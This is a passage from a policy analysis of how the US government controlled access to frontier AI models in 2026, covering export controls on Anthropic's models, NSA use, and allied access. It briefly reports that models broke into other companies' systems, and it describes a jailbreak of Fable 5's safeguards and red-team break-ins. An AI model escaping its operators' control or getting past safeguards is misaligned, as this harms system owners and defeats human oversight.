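Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. For the partners, she wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Liu admits that adding another assessor would require more time and money.

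These centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. They could catch a technical error but might hesitate to say that the NSA had designated a model for the wrong reasons.

Administration officials disagree about who should do the testing. Some want to send it through the NSA, according to Gold's sources. Others reply that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. The two agencies can work together, as they did in October when they and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for AI agents that escape their operators' control during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

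The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November, would make government reviews of AI compulsory and give the NSA more power. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

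| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory for covered models |
| Dangers examined | Cyber capabilities | Cyber threats, and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| After the review | The developer may release the model whatever the result | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
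| Source | Federal Register | MeriTalk |

### Mythos inside the government

The NSA is also a user. It collects foreign intelligence by intercepting communications and breaking into computers, and it helps protect military and classified networks. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources saying the agency was using Mythos Preview. eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* adds that the agency was using it to scan its own systems for flaws. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) says Reuters could not immediately verify the story, but later accounts of the agency losing access support it.

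CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, did not have access to Mythos Preview. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from 21 April, reports that Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. The administration had cut CISA's capacity over the previous year, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil there explained the delay in access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had reported on 16 April that the White House was discussing wider use of the model across the federal government.

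The best-known claim about the NSA's results comes second-hand from Senator Mark Warner, who said on 11 June that General Joshua Rudd, the agency's head, had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Many people online took this to mean the model had attacked the NSA. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was red-teaming, a form of authorised penetration testing.

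IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the NSA has made no official statement. The public doesn't know how many systems the testers attacked, what access they started with, or how much of the work the model did alone. A red team that begins inside a network with a valid login has a much easier task than a foreign spy. Although the remark is good evidence that the NSA tested Mythos on sensitive networks, we can't infer much from it about how easily an outsider could break into them.

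Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 in June, after the directive, which the government justified on national-security grounds, led Anthropic to withdraw the model. One of Defense One's two sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. But the official quoted by The Economist's editor said the red teams had lost access to Mythos altogether, because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing.

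### Hospitals, utilities and banks

The June order also directed CISA to help defenders with less money get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These defenders included state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities. The largest banks needed this help less, since JPMorganChase had been in Project Glasswing from the start.

The order gave much of the work to the Treasury, which usually deals with the financial system. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real and decide which to fix first. The clearinghouse could reduce duplicated work in finding and reporting flaws, but it would also gather many unfixed flaws in one place. The Treasury had to consult the NSA in setting it up, and the order does not bar intelligence agencies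 from using these flaws before fixes are ready.

Amazon had already contacted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with its safety concerns about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A source in the article says companies and infrastructure operators trust him as "a sober actor". The broadest official warning came on 22 June from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It said frontier models could sharply change the cyber threat within months by speeding up both attackers and defenders, Defense One reports.

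### The government's share of computing capacity

In April Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, which would have more than doubled the programme, but the White House refused. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes concerns about security and that more customers might limit the government's own use. David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to add more.

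This rests on one newspaper's account of private discussions, which doesn't show how much weight officials gave each concern. The security concern alone could have justified the refusal. But if the capacity concern was real, the government was deciding whether hospitals and software companies could have any computing capacity while competing with them for it.

The refusal did not last long. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June. New capacity may have arrived sooner than officials expected, or the White House may have become less worried about security.

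### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

While the NSA was using Mythos, its parent department was trying to stop using Anthropic's products. In February 2026 the government asked the company to remove guardrails from its AI tools. Anthropic refused because it feared the military would use the tools for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban*.

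Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger the department's systems. The department moved to cut off the company and make its contractors do the same, and lawsuits followed. Axios observed that in April the military was using more of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened US security.

The two positions are compatible, but only barely. An agency might accept a model in a controlled search for flaws and still refuse to build it into weapons if the supplier wants to set limits on them. But that would be an objection to Anthropic's terms, not a finding that its software is unsafe. The NSA's willingness to run Mythos on sensitive networks suggests that the terms were the issue.

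The rest of the government did not consistently follow Hegseth's lead. A source told Axios that officials saw Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" of the two. In June, after meeting Dario Amodei at the G7 summit, Trump said he no longer considered Amodei a national-security threat. A federal court ruled in late August that the label must be removed, though Gold reports that a related case was still pending.

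The dispute reveals little about foreign espionage, because Anthropic reportedly objected to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The reports on the NSA describe searches of its own systems and authorised tests of government networks. None describes an operation against a foreign target, though any such operation would be secret. General Rudd also leads US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in computer networks, so foreign governments are unlikely to assume that only defensive teams have the model.

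### Whether a user can be an impartial judge

The April refusal is the strongest reason for doubt. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, officials kept a defensive tool from about 70 companies partly to protect their own supply. A reviewer who did not use the model would not have had that motive. An intelligence agency might also prefer a slow, narrow release so that it can exploit the flaws before vendors fix them.

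Self-interest could also bias the government in other directions. Officials who rely on a model may be slow to conclude that it is unsafe. They may also be too hard on a company that has sued their department. Transformer's account of the June directive suggests that personal influence mattered a good deal. CAISI had apparently tested Mythos days before the government forced it offline, but CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision.

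However, users know things that outside testers can't learn. A red team with permission to attack classified networks can find out how a model performs against real defences, which AISI's simulated networks only approximate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that some risks are hard for anyone but the government to measure, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Federal agencies also run the same commercial software as everyone else, so leaving a flaw unfixed endangers them too. Others who might judge a model also have interests in the outcome, since a developer makes money from a release and a private testing company may depend on developers for contracts.

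These arguments justify giving government agencies early access and taking their measurements seriously, but do little to justify letting the same officials choose the other customers. A second cleared team can check a measurement of hacking skill by repeating it. But choosing who gets a scarce model means weighing other organisations' needs against the government's own, and neither a security clearance nor experience with the model makes an official neutral.

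Britain doesn't fully separate the roles of tester and user either. AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, which also includes the National Cyber Security Centre. But AISI publishes many of its results, so outsiders can compare them with a developer's claims. In the US, the NSA's assessments are classified and CAISSI has stopped publishing. Liu's outside assessors would make the measurements more trustworthy, and published criteria would make it harder to favour particular partners. Neither would have revealed why the White House turned away the 70 companies. The government would have to disclose how much of a developer's capacity it was reserving for itself to make that clear.

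## Governments deciding who else may have access

In April 2026 the White House kept about 70 companies out of Project Glasswing just by objecting to Anthropic's plan. On 12 June the US government used its legal powers instead, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

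### The June directive

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

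The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays his view that the directive was a reluctant last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic called the weakness narrow. When it withdrew the models, it complained that the government had not given it a detailed written case.

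The directive covered anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Asking users for a passport at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers point out that a request can also reach a model through another company's software, an internal tool or an automated agent, and the developer may not know who sent it. Reddie suggests that shutting down completely may also have served a political purpose, and it certainly made the order's consequences obvious. But practical reasons seem enough to explain the shutdown. Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check,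 and on the government's theory, serving any foreign user it missed would have been an unlicensed export.

### How serious the weakness was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

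Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's filters, which it calls classifiers, to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. It says Amazon's method reached only that material. A "universal jailbreak", which unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour, would be much worse, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June.

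Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic, which had an incentive to play the problem down. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government has published no evidence that Amazon's method gave users more than they could get from other models.

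The finding therefore looks minor. An official who heard about it on 12 June could still have worried that a weakness discovered within three days would soon lead to worse ones. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the case, on the government's behalf, for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. That is a good argument for an emergency order lasting a few days, but it weakens with each week the order continues without published evidence.

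The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
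- How easily can someone else find or obtain it?

Amazon's method would score low on the first question if judged by Anthropic's evidence. The proposal comes from companies that would benefit from low scores, so a government using it would need to do its own scoring.

### When using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's export rules cover "technology" as well as goods. The department normally has to publish a draft and take comments before adding a new control, but it can also privately notify one company that a transaction now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, whereas the June directive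 covered every foreign person.

In its letter, Commerce relied on two kinds of export that the law recognises. The first is sending an item abroad. The second, a "deemed export", is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

Neither obviously describes what happens when the French engineer in Boston uses Fable 5. She types a request, Anthropic's computers process it, and she gets text back, but the model never leaves those computers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control, and controlling each would affect different people.

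| What counts as the export | Who would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign staff who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Certain answers, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks | Foreign users who would receive those answers | Commerce's letter named the models, not any kind of answer |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Commerce has not traditionally treated the use of online software as an export |

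Only the last theory supports an order as broad as the June directive. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little support for that theory in the existing rules. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department classed cloud computing, in which customers use someone else's machines over the internet, as a service outside its export rules. Members of the House of Representatives evidently doubted that Commerce could already control foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, because in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such use.

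Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a vast number of questions. If a rival can copy much of a model this way, selling its answers is much like releasing the technology. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers distill models.

Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code before running it. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to the source, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one. The comparison is convincing for someone who asks a few hundred questions, but less so for a laboratory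 that sends millions. A rule aimed at such laboratories could limit the volume of use without restricting the engineer in Boston.

The provisions Commerce cited were also a poor fit. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. But the directive also covered Canadians and Germans, and Commerce did not identify the military-intelligence use it feared. The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That statute seems more relevant, but it does not settle whether using a model is an export.

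Other legal routes also had problems. A Biden administration rule had put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that giving someone online access to a model is not a release, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The case ended after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

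The courts have yet to decide whether remote use is an export, and whether Commerce can stop foreigners inside the United States from using a hosted model. Anthropic might also have argued that a model on general sale falls under an exemption for widely available software. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal basis plausible. Harvard Law Review, which had seen the letter, judged its legal basis "novel and uncertain". The uncertainty probably helps the government, because a developer losing customers every day has more reason to negotiate than to spend months challenging the order in court.

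### The approved list and the end of the controls

Anthropic negotiated, and on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Indian Express reports, citing an unnamed source, that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them Fortune 500 companies or members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

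The shutdown had happened because Anthropic could not tell a user's nationality. The list avoided this problem by giving access to everyone in an approved organisation, since Anthropic could tell which organisation an account belonged to. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign researchers use the models again. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on the weights might bar some of the people needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

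Mythos 5 had come back while Fable 5 was still unavailable, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This order is understandable because Mythos 5 was for organisations that the government had approved by name. Fable 5 was for the general public, whom Anthropic does not vet, so its safety depended on the filters that Amazon had partly bypassed.

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day. It did not restore Mythos 5 to everyone who had been due to have it, because it was still discussing access with the government for the rest of its Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

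Lutnick attached conditions. *Anthropic Export Controls*, a report from The AZB, a minor outlet, says his letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to look harder for security risks, work with officials on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licences if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also reports that the department kept the power to withdraw access.

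Anthropic published a longer set of promises. It will give government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and its staff will help with the tests. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. It will also set aside "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Officials had reportedly worried in April about keeping enough capacity for themselves.

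Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Many of Anthropic's promises extend work it was already doing with the government. But the promises were not entirely voluntary, because Anthropic made them to a department that had just taken its best products off the market and could do so again.

### GPT-5.6 and the twenty customers

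OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but began restricting it at the government's request on the same day that Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for the approved list. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI had roughly 20 approved customers and had named none of them.

The government's role in choosing the customers is not entirely clear. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with officials, which could mean only that it sent them a list. News reports said the administration had approved the customers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". He seems unlikely to have complained if officials had just received the names.

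*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. General release followed on 9 July. Customers outside the chosen group waited about two weeks, slightly less than the time Fable 5 was offline.

Commerce had used a formal order against Anthropic, and once the order leaked, other people could read and criticise its legal basis. OpenAI instead received a request. A request is harder to challenge than an order, even if it seems gentler, because an excluded customer has no order to take to court and OpenAI can't show that anyone forced it to comply. OpenAI had also recently seen what the government could do to a developer. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls on Anthropic an implicit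 threat to every later frontier model. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

### Gold Eagle

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June executive order had called for. CNBC reported on 17 July that the government would also use it to control who got new models.

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Glasswing and Daybreak (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, reprinted by ChinaTechNews, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), one of CNBC's sources described Gold Eagle as a central body with authority to decide which partners received new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access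 to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now need government approval.

A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases by private companies, and the White House described participation as voluntary. Even if developers are free to release models whenever they like, officials could still choose who receives them first, as CNBC's sources said they were doing. The denial is also hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement, quoted in Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The official may have meant that Fable 5 was an exception because it was under export controls at the time, but the administration reportedly also cleared GPT-5.6, which was not under those controls.

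The clearinghouse could reasonably advise on access, because it should know which organisations maintain badly flawed software and could use a better model to repair it. But if it also controls access, companies may join and share their software flaws to please it, whether or not they think this makes anyone safer.

CNBC's account comes from two unnamed people, and later events only partly support it. In October, Anthropic limited joint review with the government to the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program and kept decisions on the lower tiers to itself. The administration may have wanted less control than CNBC's sources expected, or may have given some up by the autumn. It may also still influence decisions on the lower tiers informally, which would not appear in the published terms.

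### The September accord and the new Congress

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord on advanced AI with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House presented an executive order the same day, and that the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

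The accord is voluntary and deals mainly with how companies supervise themselves, for example through internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The companies and the administration's AI task force set dates for some of this on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the main ones:

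- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for these internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

These measures respond to the summer's incidents, in which developers' own models broke into other companies' systems. They don't address which customers may have access to a model, so a company could meet every deadline and still be asked to limit its next model to 20 firms.

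On 4 October, Trump also put an intelligence official in charge of federal work on the subject, naming Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's post gives him a view of foreign threats that Commerce lacks. But he also oversees intelligence agencies, some of which want to use these models themselves, so his appointment does little to reassure anyone who worries that officials will favour their own agencies.

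The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The election had not changed the law on access by early December, and its first effect will probably be more questions from Congress. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, expects Democrats to investigate Commerce's decisions on chip exports and ask what has happened to CAISI since its renaming. A bipartisan group of House members had already written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the legal basis of the Anthropic directive, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls*. From January, Democrats will be able to use House and Senate committees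 to demand answers by subpoena.

Passing a law will be harder. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump can veto them. Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need two thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Bipartisan proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, have the best chance. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Her proposals would help decide when a model is fit for release, but would not settle who may use it until then.

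### Who should decide

One argument for state control is that if a developer gives a model to a careless or dishonest customer, much of the damage falls on hospitals, banks and others who had no say in the decision. Reddie notes that developers now control access to a strategic technology, but their commercial incentives may not match the public interest. A government may also know things about an applicant that a developer cannot find out, such as whether any of the applicant's staff have been recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

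Some of the strongest support for a government role comes from critics of this government's actions. Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the state should be able to block or deter a model's deployment if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to act against a dangerous model, and even that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate.

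These arguments support a power to stop a release, but not letting officials choose the customers. Altman made this distinction when he called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objected to the government picking who could buy the model.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, objected to the secrecy. Its legislative counsel, John Coleman, said after the letter of 26 June, "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded". He thought this gave the government too much power and raised questions about the rule of law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding access company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

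The government has given partial answers, but none explains why one hospital or software company was on the list and another was not. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress on the risks and that safeguards were now sufficient to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. The White House said it was collaborating with developers on the challenges of a fast-growing technology, and later that participation was voluntary. Officials could add that an emergency left no time for a formal process, but that would not explain the selection either.

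Developers choose customers in private too. Anthropic described what it was looking for in Glasswing partners but did not name the organisations it added in June. Still, a company that Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI or Google. If the government controls every developer's list, one refusal can shut a company out of all of them. The government therefore owes applicants reasons and a chance to object, which a private seller may not owe them.

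Secrecy also makes favouritism easy to hide. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one developer's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the worry is that outsiders couldn't tell if it had without published criteria.

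Anthropic's treatment gives this worry some basis. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes the government as making a public example of Anthropic. But officials restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted to punish Anthropic. OpenAI got a polite request while Anthropic got an order, but OpenAI complied, and Sacks says Anthropic had refused an earlier request.

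Delay also has a strategic drawback. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told reporters that the longer American companies lack a system for releasing new models widely, the more likely China is to catch up. A two-week delay probably matters little, but an unpredictable delay before every major release would matter more, since developers and their customers could not plan around it.

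A better system could keep the emergency power but remove much of the discretion. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Liu proposes publishing the criteria for access lists. This would not require publishing the names, from which attackers might learn where to look for the model.

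Disclosure would have been the most useful of these in June, because independent researchers could have checked within days whether Amazon's method gave users anything that weaker models did not. Court review would have helped less, since Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, before any judge had ruled. A right to sue would have protected Anthropic's customers less than an emergency order that expired after a few days unless the government published its evidence.

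## Which allies are let in, and what they can do if access is withdrawn

Australia's security agencies got access to Mythos because their country is a close ally, but they had no guarantee of keeping it. They had been using the model for about two weeks when the June directive cut them off. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored access for approved American organisations, but the Australians were still waiting in July.

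Allied access comes in four degrees:

1. The ally receives findings, meaning that someone with the model tells it about flaws in software it uses.
2. The ally tests the model, to learn what it could do in an attacker's hands.
3. The ally uses the model in its daily defence, for example to search its own code or investigate break-ins.
4. The ally holds a guarantee that its access will last, or at least that nobody will end it without notice.

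The developer and its government give up more with each step. They give up almost nothing by passing on findings. A test uses some computing capacity for a few weeks. Daily use takes up capacity for as long as it continues, and the ally begins to build its defences around the model. A guarantee takes away the producing state's freedom to change its mind, which may be why none of the arrangements announced in 2026 included one.

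### Who has which kind of access

Findings are shared most widely, since anyone can install a published fix. An ally would be better protected if it heard about a serious flaw before the fix was ready and could guard against it in the meantime. Glasswing partners may pass on such warnings, but an outside government has no right to them.

Britain is the clearest example of an ally that tests powerful AI models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UK was one of only a few countries that could evaluate Mythos at first. But by September, the UK's AI Security Institute had not received Mythos 5.1, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. The institute was still testing OpenAI's newest models in December.

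OpenAI also said in June that it was working on cyber testing, evaluation and standards with government bodies in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the EU, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. That work could range from running a model to attending meetings about standards, so it is weak evidence that Canada or South Korea has tested a model.

In June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to more than 15 countries. It did not name the countries or the organisations that joined, so its announcement does not show whether any were Korean or Indian. Anthropic did say that many of the new organisations maintain software that governments rely on.

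US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on a visit that ended on 13 May, told Japan that its government and financial institutions would have Mythos within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI*. Access came slightly late, in June. Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* quotes the cybersecurity minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, who was pleased that "the door opened" to like-minded countries. Major Japanese banks already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. An American cabinet member had set the date on which a private company would give a foreign government access, only weeks after the White House stopped the same company from adding 70 customers.

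The European Union waited longer for access. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but the two sides spent months disagreeing about the type and scope of that access, Bloomberg reports. The June directive complicated the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos stayed uncertain even after Commerce lifted its controls. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which had already been released.

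ENISA had done much better with OpenAI, as a regular user rather than a tester. Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos, le modèle d'IA le plus puissant* reports that by the same day it already had GPT-6 Astra, a week after the model's launch. Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) reports that ENISA and CERT-EU used several frontier models to review 27 software projects, and that maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed.

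NATO is the largest known allied user. In March OpenAI was only considering work on the alliance's unclassified networks, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. On 17 November the company announced a partnership at a NATO conference in Izmir. By then it was supplying the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which gives the alliance's core institutions access to the models. Those institutions had used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

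That many tokens is enough for 3,000 attempts at AISI's simulated corporate network, at the testers' limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The tokens would cost $2.4 million at $8 per million, the list price for input to GPT-6.2 Astra, though NATO may use cheaper models or pay less. Because the figure is given as "up to", it describes the busiest month, not a typical one. It shows that NATO staff rely on the models heavily, but doesn't measure how many flaws they found or attacks they stopped.

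NATO has not committed itself exclusively to OpenAI. The agency's head, Dylan Browne, said that wider use would help it "evaluate competing solutions", so he evidently expects to have a choice. The alliance is also training people to use the models for more than checking code. At its 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, participants built and ran AI agents for cyber operations inside OpenAI's Daybreak, under human supervision.

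Elsewhere in Europe, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland have access, according to OpenAI. Only Poland's use is well documented. Poland's emergency team found the flaws in MikroTik's routers, then confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the team had already seen. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine has a more useful form of access than several US treaty allies, although it has no alliance treaty with the US.

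| Ally | Model | Access on the public record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mythos | Testing from April; no Mythos 5.1 by September | Bloomberg |
| EU | Mythos 5 | Testing from September | Bloomberg |
| EU | OpenAI's models | Defensive use | Help Net Security |
| Japan | Mythos and, for banks, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defensive use from spring 2026, before the June directive | Japan Today |
| Australia | Mythos Preview | Defensive use for two weeks, then none | Information Age |
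| NATO, Poland, Ukraine | OpenAI's models | Defensive use | OpenAI |
| France, Germany | OpenAI's models | Access for defence, with no published results | OpenAI |
| Canada, South Korea | OpenAI's models | Joint work on testing and standards | ITPro |

Subsidies for allied users may not last either. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the US and abroad in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). But the programme starts in the US, and OpenAI intends to spend the money within six months, according to Mitchell's *OpenAI launches Daybreak for frontline defenders* (2026). A foreign water company that joins near the end could have to pay full price almost immediately.

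### What the June directive did to allies

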